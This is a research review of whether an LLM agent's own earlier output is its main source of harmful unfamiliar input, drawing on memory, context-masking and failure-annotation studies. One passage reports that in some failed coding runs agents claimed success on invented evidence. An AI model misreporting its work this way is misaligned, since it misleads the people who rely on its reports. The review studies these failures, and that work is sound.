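Every kind of memory did better on average than none, despite the paper's title. Stored rules were less useful than the runs they came from, and adding the rules to the runs lowered the average by about four points. In the last design, Anti-Persistence, the harness retrieves runs that resemble the new task and either shows them directly or has the model write advice from them. It deletes the advice when the task is over.

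To test the effect of deleting the advice, the researchers ran a version that stored it for later use. Storing it lowered the success rate in all four combinations of model and task. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the rate fell from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on the household tasks and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on the shopping tasks. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell by only 3.3 and 6.7 points.

The losses for Qwen3-Coder-Next are too small to rely on. Anti-Persistence gives recent results slightly more weight when it chooses what kind of advice to write, and changing that weight alone moved the results by as much as these losses. With three other settings of the weight, the version that discarded its advice solved between 87.3 and 90.0 percent of the household tasks, fewer than the 92.7 percent solved by the version that stored it. With those settings, the two versions did about equally well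 on the shopping tasks. The losses for Llama 4 Scout are much larger than these changes.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou attribute the harm to what they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent has stored the rule about kitchen cabinets, but the cups are usually on the dining table. In later tasks it searches the cabinets first, and some of these runs still succeed. A model that extracts lessons from the runs then writes the same rule again, because the successful ones began with the cabinets. Deleting the original rule would not stop this, because the runs it influenced remain in memory.

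Their evidence for this loop is indirect. They flagged rules that were associated with lower success in later tasks, and found that new rules were associated with the earlier rules used in the runs that produced them. Hard tasks could produce both bad runs and bad rules without any rule causing another. Stored advice that was right for one task may also do harm if the agent applies it to a different one, or if it takes up space in the context that a useful example would have filled.

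Discarding bad advice stops the agent from reading it, but runs that followed the advice stay in memory and can mislead the model that writes the next piece of advice. For their analysis, the researchers labeled each stored run with the rules the agent had read during it. A harness could use these labels to find and re-examine every run that a faulty rule had influenced, but none of the designs they tested did so.

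## Is an agent's own output its main source of unfamiliar input?

An agent rereads its earlier text at almost every step, and errors in that text can lead to further errors. Its own output may therefore be its main source of off-distribution input, ahead of odd tasks, unfamiliar tools and strange web pages. If so, developers should put more effort into training agents to cope with their own mistakes than into widening the range of training tasks. Whether this is true depends on what "off-distribution" means and on several premises, some much better supported than others.

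### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

A context can differ from the text that people write, or from the contexts that a particular model was trained on, which may include the model's own text. It can also be harmful, meaning that the model does worse with it than with a suitable alternative. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

A model's own text is a good example, because the model usually finds it unsurprising. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability under the model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write one word 60 percent of the time and another word 40 percent of the time, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average surprise is then

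0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.78 nats for the words people write

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats for the words the model samples

The order can reverse if the model spreads its probabilities more evenly than people do. But greedy decoding and low temperatures favour the least surprising tokens. The model's own probabilities therefore don't reveal a confident mistake, even one that no careful writer would make.

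Unfamiliar text can also be harmless. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (*The Complexity Trap*, 2025) ran coding agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." People do not write documents made up largely of such lines, yet across five model setups the share of solved issues changed by −2.0, +1.6, +1.4, +2.8 and −4.0 percentage points. Only the last, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, was statistically significant.

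| Context | Unlike what people write? | Unlike the model's training contexts? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare before a science question | No, except for the combination | Probably | Very, for GPT-OSS-120B; not for Gemini 3 Flash |
| Placeholders instead of old tool results | Yes | Depends on the agent runs used in training | Rarely |
| A fluent wrong solution to the same problem | Barely | Partly | Yes, for most open-weight reasoning models |
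| The model's own correct reply | Slightly | Not after reinforcement learning | Rarely |

For reliability, only harm matters directly. Unlikeness matters to the extent that it predicts harm, and in these four cases it predicts harm poorly.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument for the claim is as follows.

1. Much of an agent's context is text that it wrote or caused.
2. Its training contained few contexts of this kind.
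3. Such contexts make the agent less accurate.
4. Other unfamiliar input does less damage.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are about the same text. If most of an agent's notes are correct and the few wrong ones cause the harm, the first premise is true of its notes in general, but the third is true only of the wrong ones.

### How much of the context an agent writes

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini three times on each of 50 coding issues. Averaged over all turns, tool results made up about 84 percent of the tokens in a turn, and the model's reasoning and commands made up about 16 percent. These figures exclude the general instructions and the task, so the model's share of the whole context is even lower.

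It also depends on what the harness removes. The table below assumes 5,000 tokens of opening instructions and turns of 1,000 tokens, split 160 to 840 as in the measurement. In the last column, the harness keeps only the ten latest tool results and replaces each older one with a ten-token placeholder.

| Turns so far | Self-written share, full history | Self-written share, old results masked |
|---|---|---|
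| 6 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 50 | 15% | 37% |
| 200 | 16% | 68% |

Developers mask old tool results because it roughly halves the cost of most runs. Masking also leaves an agent's context consisting mainly of its own words. If self-written text were harmful in itself, long runs with masking should have gone noticeably worse, but mostly they did not. This evidence is indirect, because masking also removes clutter, and that benefit could hide some harm.

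Counting only the tokens an agent wrote itself therefore gives the premise little support for software agents with a full history. The premise is supported almost automatically if the count also includes text that the agent's actions brought into its context, because nearly everything after the opening instructions is a response to something the agent did. But most of that text, such as a source file that people wrote years ago, would be the same no matter who requested it.

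Old copies of files are harder to classify as the agent's own output or outside input. When an agent reads a file and then edits it, the first copy stays in the context but no longer matches the file. People may have written the text, but the agent's command brought it into the context and the agent's edit made it out of date. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) found that 26 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads (834 of 3,207) were of files it had already read. In one run, the agent read a speech-recognition file and edited it, then based a second edit on the old copy, and the second edit failed.

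Zheng and colleagues changed the harness so that the context held one copy of each file the agent had asked for, updated before every step. On 573 coding tasks, agents used 9 to 50 percent fewer input tokens and up to 37 percent fewer steps, while solving about as many tasks. Outdated copies evidently wasted effort, but removing them did not prevent many failures.

#### A real run, line by line

A token count doesn't show which tokens matter. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the program Git.

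| Step | What enters the context | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The task and general instructions | external |
| 2 | A command to find the repository and move into it | self-written |
| | Nothing, because the command fails without a message | self-caused |
| 6 | Commands to set up a branch in Git | self-written |
| | Nothing | self-caused |
| 7–22 | The pages of the website, written to the wrong folder | self-written |
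| | No error messages | self-caused |
| 23 | A command to add the pages to Git | self-written |
| | A message that this is not a Git repository | self-caused |

The agent mistook the empty result in step 2 for success. That result has no tokens, so a count of unfamiliar text would not include it. The web pages are ordinary, and programmers have often quoted the final error message online. The run failed even though hardly anything in its context is unlike human text.

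The proportions also differ from those in Lindenbauer and colleagues' runs. The share of its input that an agent wrote itself varies with the task. An agent that repairs a large program mostly reads, while one that builds a website mostly writes.

### Whether training lacked such contexts

Teacher forcing doesn't expose a model to its own errors, but reinforcement learning on complete runs does, and developers seldom publish how much of this training a model received. It is therefore easier to defend a narrower claim than that an agent's own output is its main source of unfamiliar input. The agent may have trained on plenty of its own text, but too little that contains uncorrected mistakes.

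*AgentProcessBench* by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap could be for an agent trained only on successful runs, which Fan and colleagues describe as one of the two usual ways to train agents. They collected 1,000 runs by five models, and two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect.

| Tasks | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Incorrect steps in failed runs |
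|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several lookups (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| Research on the web and in files (GAIA) | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| Chains of function calls (BFCL) | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

If an agent were trained only on the successful runs, its training contexts would contain about a fifth to an eighth as many incorrect steps as the contexts of failed runs.

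The labelling rule exaggerates this difference. Once a step is wrong, Fan and colleagues also label every later step that depends on it as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads a date in step 3 of 10 and then does seven competent calculations with the wrong date, the rule marks eight steps as incorrect, whereas the turn accuracy used in the running-sum experiment would count one. Failed runs contain more uncorrected mistakes by definition, so the rule adds more incorrect steps to them.

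Successful runs also contain practice in recovery. In 71 percent of the 610 successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent made at least one error and later fixed it. But successful runs rarely include an agent that has followed a wrong idea for twenty steps, because few agents recover from that point. Reinforcement learning does produce such contexts, but when the reward comes only at the end, the agent learns little about how to recover from them.

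### Whether the agent's words or its mistakes do the harm

Corrupted histories made models without reasoning less accurate, and wrong drafts did the same to many reasoning models. The text contained errors in both cases, so the experiments do not show that correct self-written text is harmful.

Cuadron and Gupta used chains of coding requests to test whether agents do worse on their own code even when that code is correct. They gave agents the same later request on code by the project's developers and on the agent's own code that had passed every hidden test. Each model's success rates on the two kinds of code were within 4 points of each other. Claude Opus 5, for example, completed 94.8 percent of requests on the developers' code and 91.2 percent on its own verified code. Unnoticed mistakes, by contrast, lowered success rates by 9 to 19 points.

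The comparison has two limits. The agents had retried each earlier request until it passed, so their verified code comes partly from second and third attempts. They also read only their old code, not their old reasoning. Within those limits, agents' performance suffered a lot from mistakes left in their earlier code but little from having written that code themselves.

The premise therefore holds best for uncorrected mistakes, which are a small part of what a successful agent writes. In Fan and colleagues' data, 81 to 92 percent of steps in successful runs were correct. Removing all of an agent's own text would also remove these correct steps, which later steps build on.

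### What labelled failures reveal about other sources

Researchers have read failed runs step by step and recorded what went wrong, to compare an agent's own mistakes with other causes of failure. Sinha and colleagues searched the annotations of AgentErrorBench, a collection of failed runs published by Kunlun Zhu and colleagues in 2025, for failures that resembled self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs back to the step that introduced the fault. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and published them in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026).

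| Study | Who labelled the failures | Finding closest to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | The researchers, from existing annotations | About 20% of GAIA, 48% of ALFWorld and 33% of WebShop failures resemble self-conditioning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts, and two people decided | The decisive error comes at step 7, and its first visible sign at about step 16 (medians) |
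| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Claude, one copy per run | The fault enters 18% of the way through the run (median) |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | A language model, checked against experts on 40 runs | Planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer |

#### Early errors and late symptoms

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of 1,184 failed coding runs. One was the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure and was not necessarily the first error in the run. In half of the runs, the agent had made this error by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had reached a point after which the agent never recovered. The first outward sign of a problem came at about step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps.

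By the rough figures above, an agent has written less than a tenth of its context when it makes the decisive error. This is evidence against the idea that a long record of its own text starts most failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* places the fault similarly early in a different collection of runs, in which teams of agents did question-answering and programming tasks. Self-conditioning could still matter, because the agent's own text might make the error persist. In that study, the wrong belief persisted for a median of 67 percent of the run before the failure. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the belief before the end, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of them.

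#### How often the environment is to blame

Zhao and colleagues attribute 9.4 percent of decisive errors to the environment, such as an external service that blocks the agent. They attribute 32.8 percent to missing knowledge or skill, and 57.9 percent to what they call epistemic errors, in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it had. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, wrong decisions account for 42 percent of the faults, invented facts or results for 26 percent, and the environment for 1 percent.

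These figures seem to support the premise that other sources matter less, but the categories are based on what the agent did wrong, not on whether its input was unfamiliar. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder in a test system that lacked `sudo`, the usual command for acting as administrator. The system returned "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it had no permission and built the folder in the wrong place. They classify this as a false premise, the most common kind of decisive error at 30.7 percent, but the error could just as reasonably be attributed to the unusual environment. Nobody has counted how many of the false premises are of this kind. If many are, external text causes a much larger share of errors than 9.4 percent.

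The answer also depends on where the boundary of the agent is drawn. In 13 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the fault was present from the start, mostly because a manager agent had passed a garbled or different task to its team. This text was external input to the team members, although a model wrote it. In 26 of 58 runs by one of the systems, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the manager, and the harness then usually printed a final answer that no agent had given.

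#### Repetition as a cause or a consequence

Sinha and colleagues looked for annotations that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, another agent didn't record in its first notes which objects it had already checked, and it omitted this from all its later notes too. The ALFWorld agent seems to have copied the form of its first note, but the WebShop agent could just as well have had no better idea.

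Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour and recorded when in the run it occurred. In 24 percent of the failed runs the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and in another 15 percent it kept repeating the same approach. Together these runs account for 68 percent of the steps wasted after the point of no recovery. On this reading, much of the repetition comes after the run is already lost, so it cannot have caused the loss. However, Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable only because the agent did not recover, and the repetition may be why it did not.

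False text can also result from failure. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, and in 84 percent of these it began doing so at or after the point of no recovery.

#### What the labels cannot show

Human reviewers support some of these labels much better than others. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between their two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They report values of 0.78 to 0.94, but both reviewers worked from the same draft by a language model, which may have raised their agreement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has no measure of human agreement, although the fault it identified was within one step of a human-labelled decisive step in 59 percent of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible. In Wang, Bai and colleagues' study, the experts agreed with each other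 at 0.61 and with the language model at 0.84, so the model may have learned their final labels without the categories being clear.

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would not establish what caused a failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues have a category for the accumulation of earlier errors, but their seven categories overlap, so one run can count under several, and the counts do not give the share of failures that each category caused. Failed runs also tend to contain more than one error. In the benchmark *AgentRx* (2026), 68 percent of the failed runs of the system Magentic-One contain at least two failures, and an annotator who has to name a single root cause must choose between them.

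None of the shares has a comparison group either. If a third of the successful WebShop runs also contained repeated mistakes, the 33 percent that Sinha and colleagues found among the failed runs would not be evidence that the mistakes caused the failures. They call the correctness of steps in these tasks subjective, which is one reason they give for using a controlled task.

The amount of text an agent writes is partly a result of how well it is doing. If an agent fails fifty times at a short task, its record of its own errors is long because of those failures. In three of Fan and colleagues' four task sets, failed runs had more steps than successful ones, for example 7.8 against 4.0 on GAIA. Wang, Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need.

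### Replaying a run with each kind of text corrected

An experiment could measure how much of the harm each kind of text causes. The experimenter stops a run at a chosen step, corrects one kind of text, leaves the rest unchanged, and lets the agent continue many times from there. In the invented run about dates at the start of this report, there are three corrections to make after step 4.

| Kind of text | As it was | Corrected |
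|---|---|---|
| Self-written | "The program reads the month first" | "The program splits dates at hyphens" |
| Self-caused | Four test failures, with day and month swapped in the file | One failure, with the file restored |
| External | "One date test fails. Repair the program." | The same, with a note that the failing date contains slashes |

Let S be the share of continuations that succeed. The simplest measure of harm from self-written text is S after correcting that text minus S without any correction. When two kinds of text contain the same error, the differences for each kind do not sum to the difference from correcting both. Suppose the success rates are as follows.

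| Corrected | S |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Self-written text | 50% |
| Self-caused text | 40% |
| Both | 55% |

Correcting the agent's own words adds 30 points if it comes first, but only 15 if the self-caused text is already right, for an average of 22.5 points. Averaged the same way, correcting self-caused text adds (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. If the better task description adds 5 points in every case, correcting everything raises success from 20 to 60 percent. The agent's own words, self-caused text and the task description then account for 56, 31 and 13 percent of the 40-point gain. This average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

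The corrections are harder to make than they look from the arithmetic, because correcting an agent's command also changes the result it causes. If the experimenter corrects only the diagnosis in the example, the context shows an agent that understood the problem and then made an edit that contradicts its diagnosis. That context is also odd and might do harm of its own. A control condition in which the experimenter rewords text without changing any facts would show how much the editing alone disturbs the agent.

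The rewording control is also relevant to separating the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of errors. Correcting an error measures how much harm the error does. Measuring the harm of unfamiliar text would require keeping the facts, right or wrong, and changing only how usual the text looks. A large effect in the first experiment would not imply a large effect in the second.

The experiment needs many continuations because the outcome of each one is partly a matter of chance. Reliably distinguishing success rates of 20 and 30 percent takes about 290 continuations per condition, and three kinds of text give eight combinations, for a total of over 2,000. Running that many is easy with a small model in a simulated environment but expensive with a leading model on hour-long tasks.

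*Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to repair failed agent runs, reports that episodes in three simple environments (ALFWorld, WebShop and a grid world) can be restored exactly to any earlier point by repeating the agent's actions. The agents in those tests were models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This method can't undo an email that a coding agent has sent or a change it has made to a live database.

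*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does not take this step. Its annotators judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that a restored agent would follow again. The paper presents these as judgements about the record, which only a rerun could confirm. Other experiments have changed part of the context and rerun the agent, but none of those below corrects all three kinds of text in the same runs, so they don't give a share for each kind.

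| Experiment | Self-written text | Tool results and files | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running sum | Errors added or removed | No environment | Large for models without reasoning |
| Cuadron and Gupta, new conversation after a mistake | Removed | Faulty code stays | Close to none |
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | Kept | Old tool results removed | Mostly small |
| Zheng and colleagues | Kept | Outdated file copies replaced | Fewer steps, about as many tasks solved |

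The three experiments on coding agents found little effect on success, but the parts of the context could still matter a lot together. If a wrong idea is in both the agent's notes and its files, correcting only one lets the agent pick up the idea again from the other. For example, success might rise from 20 to 22 percent when either is corrected alone, but to 60 percent when both are. An experimenter who made only one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered.
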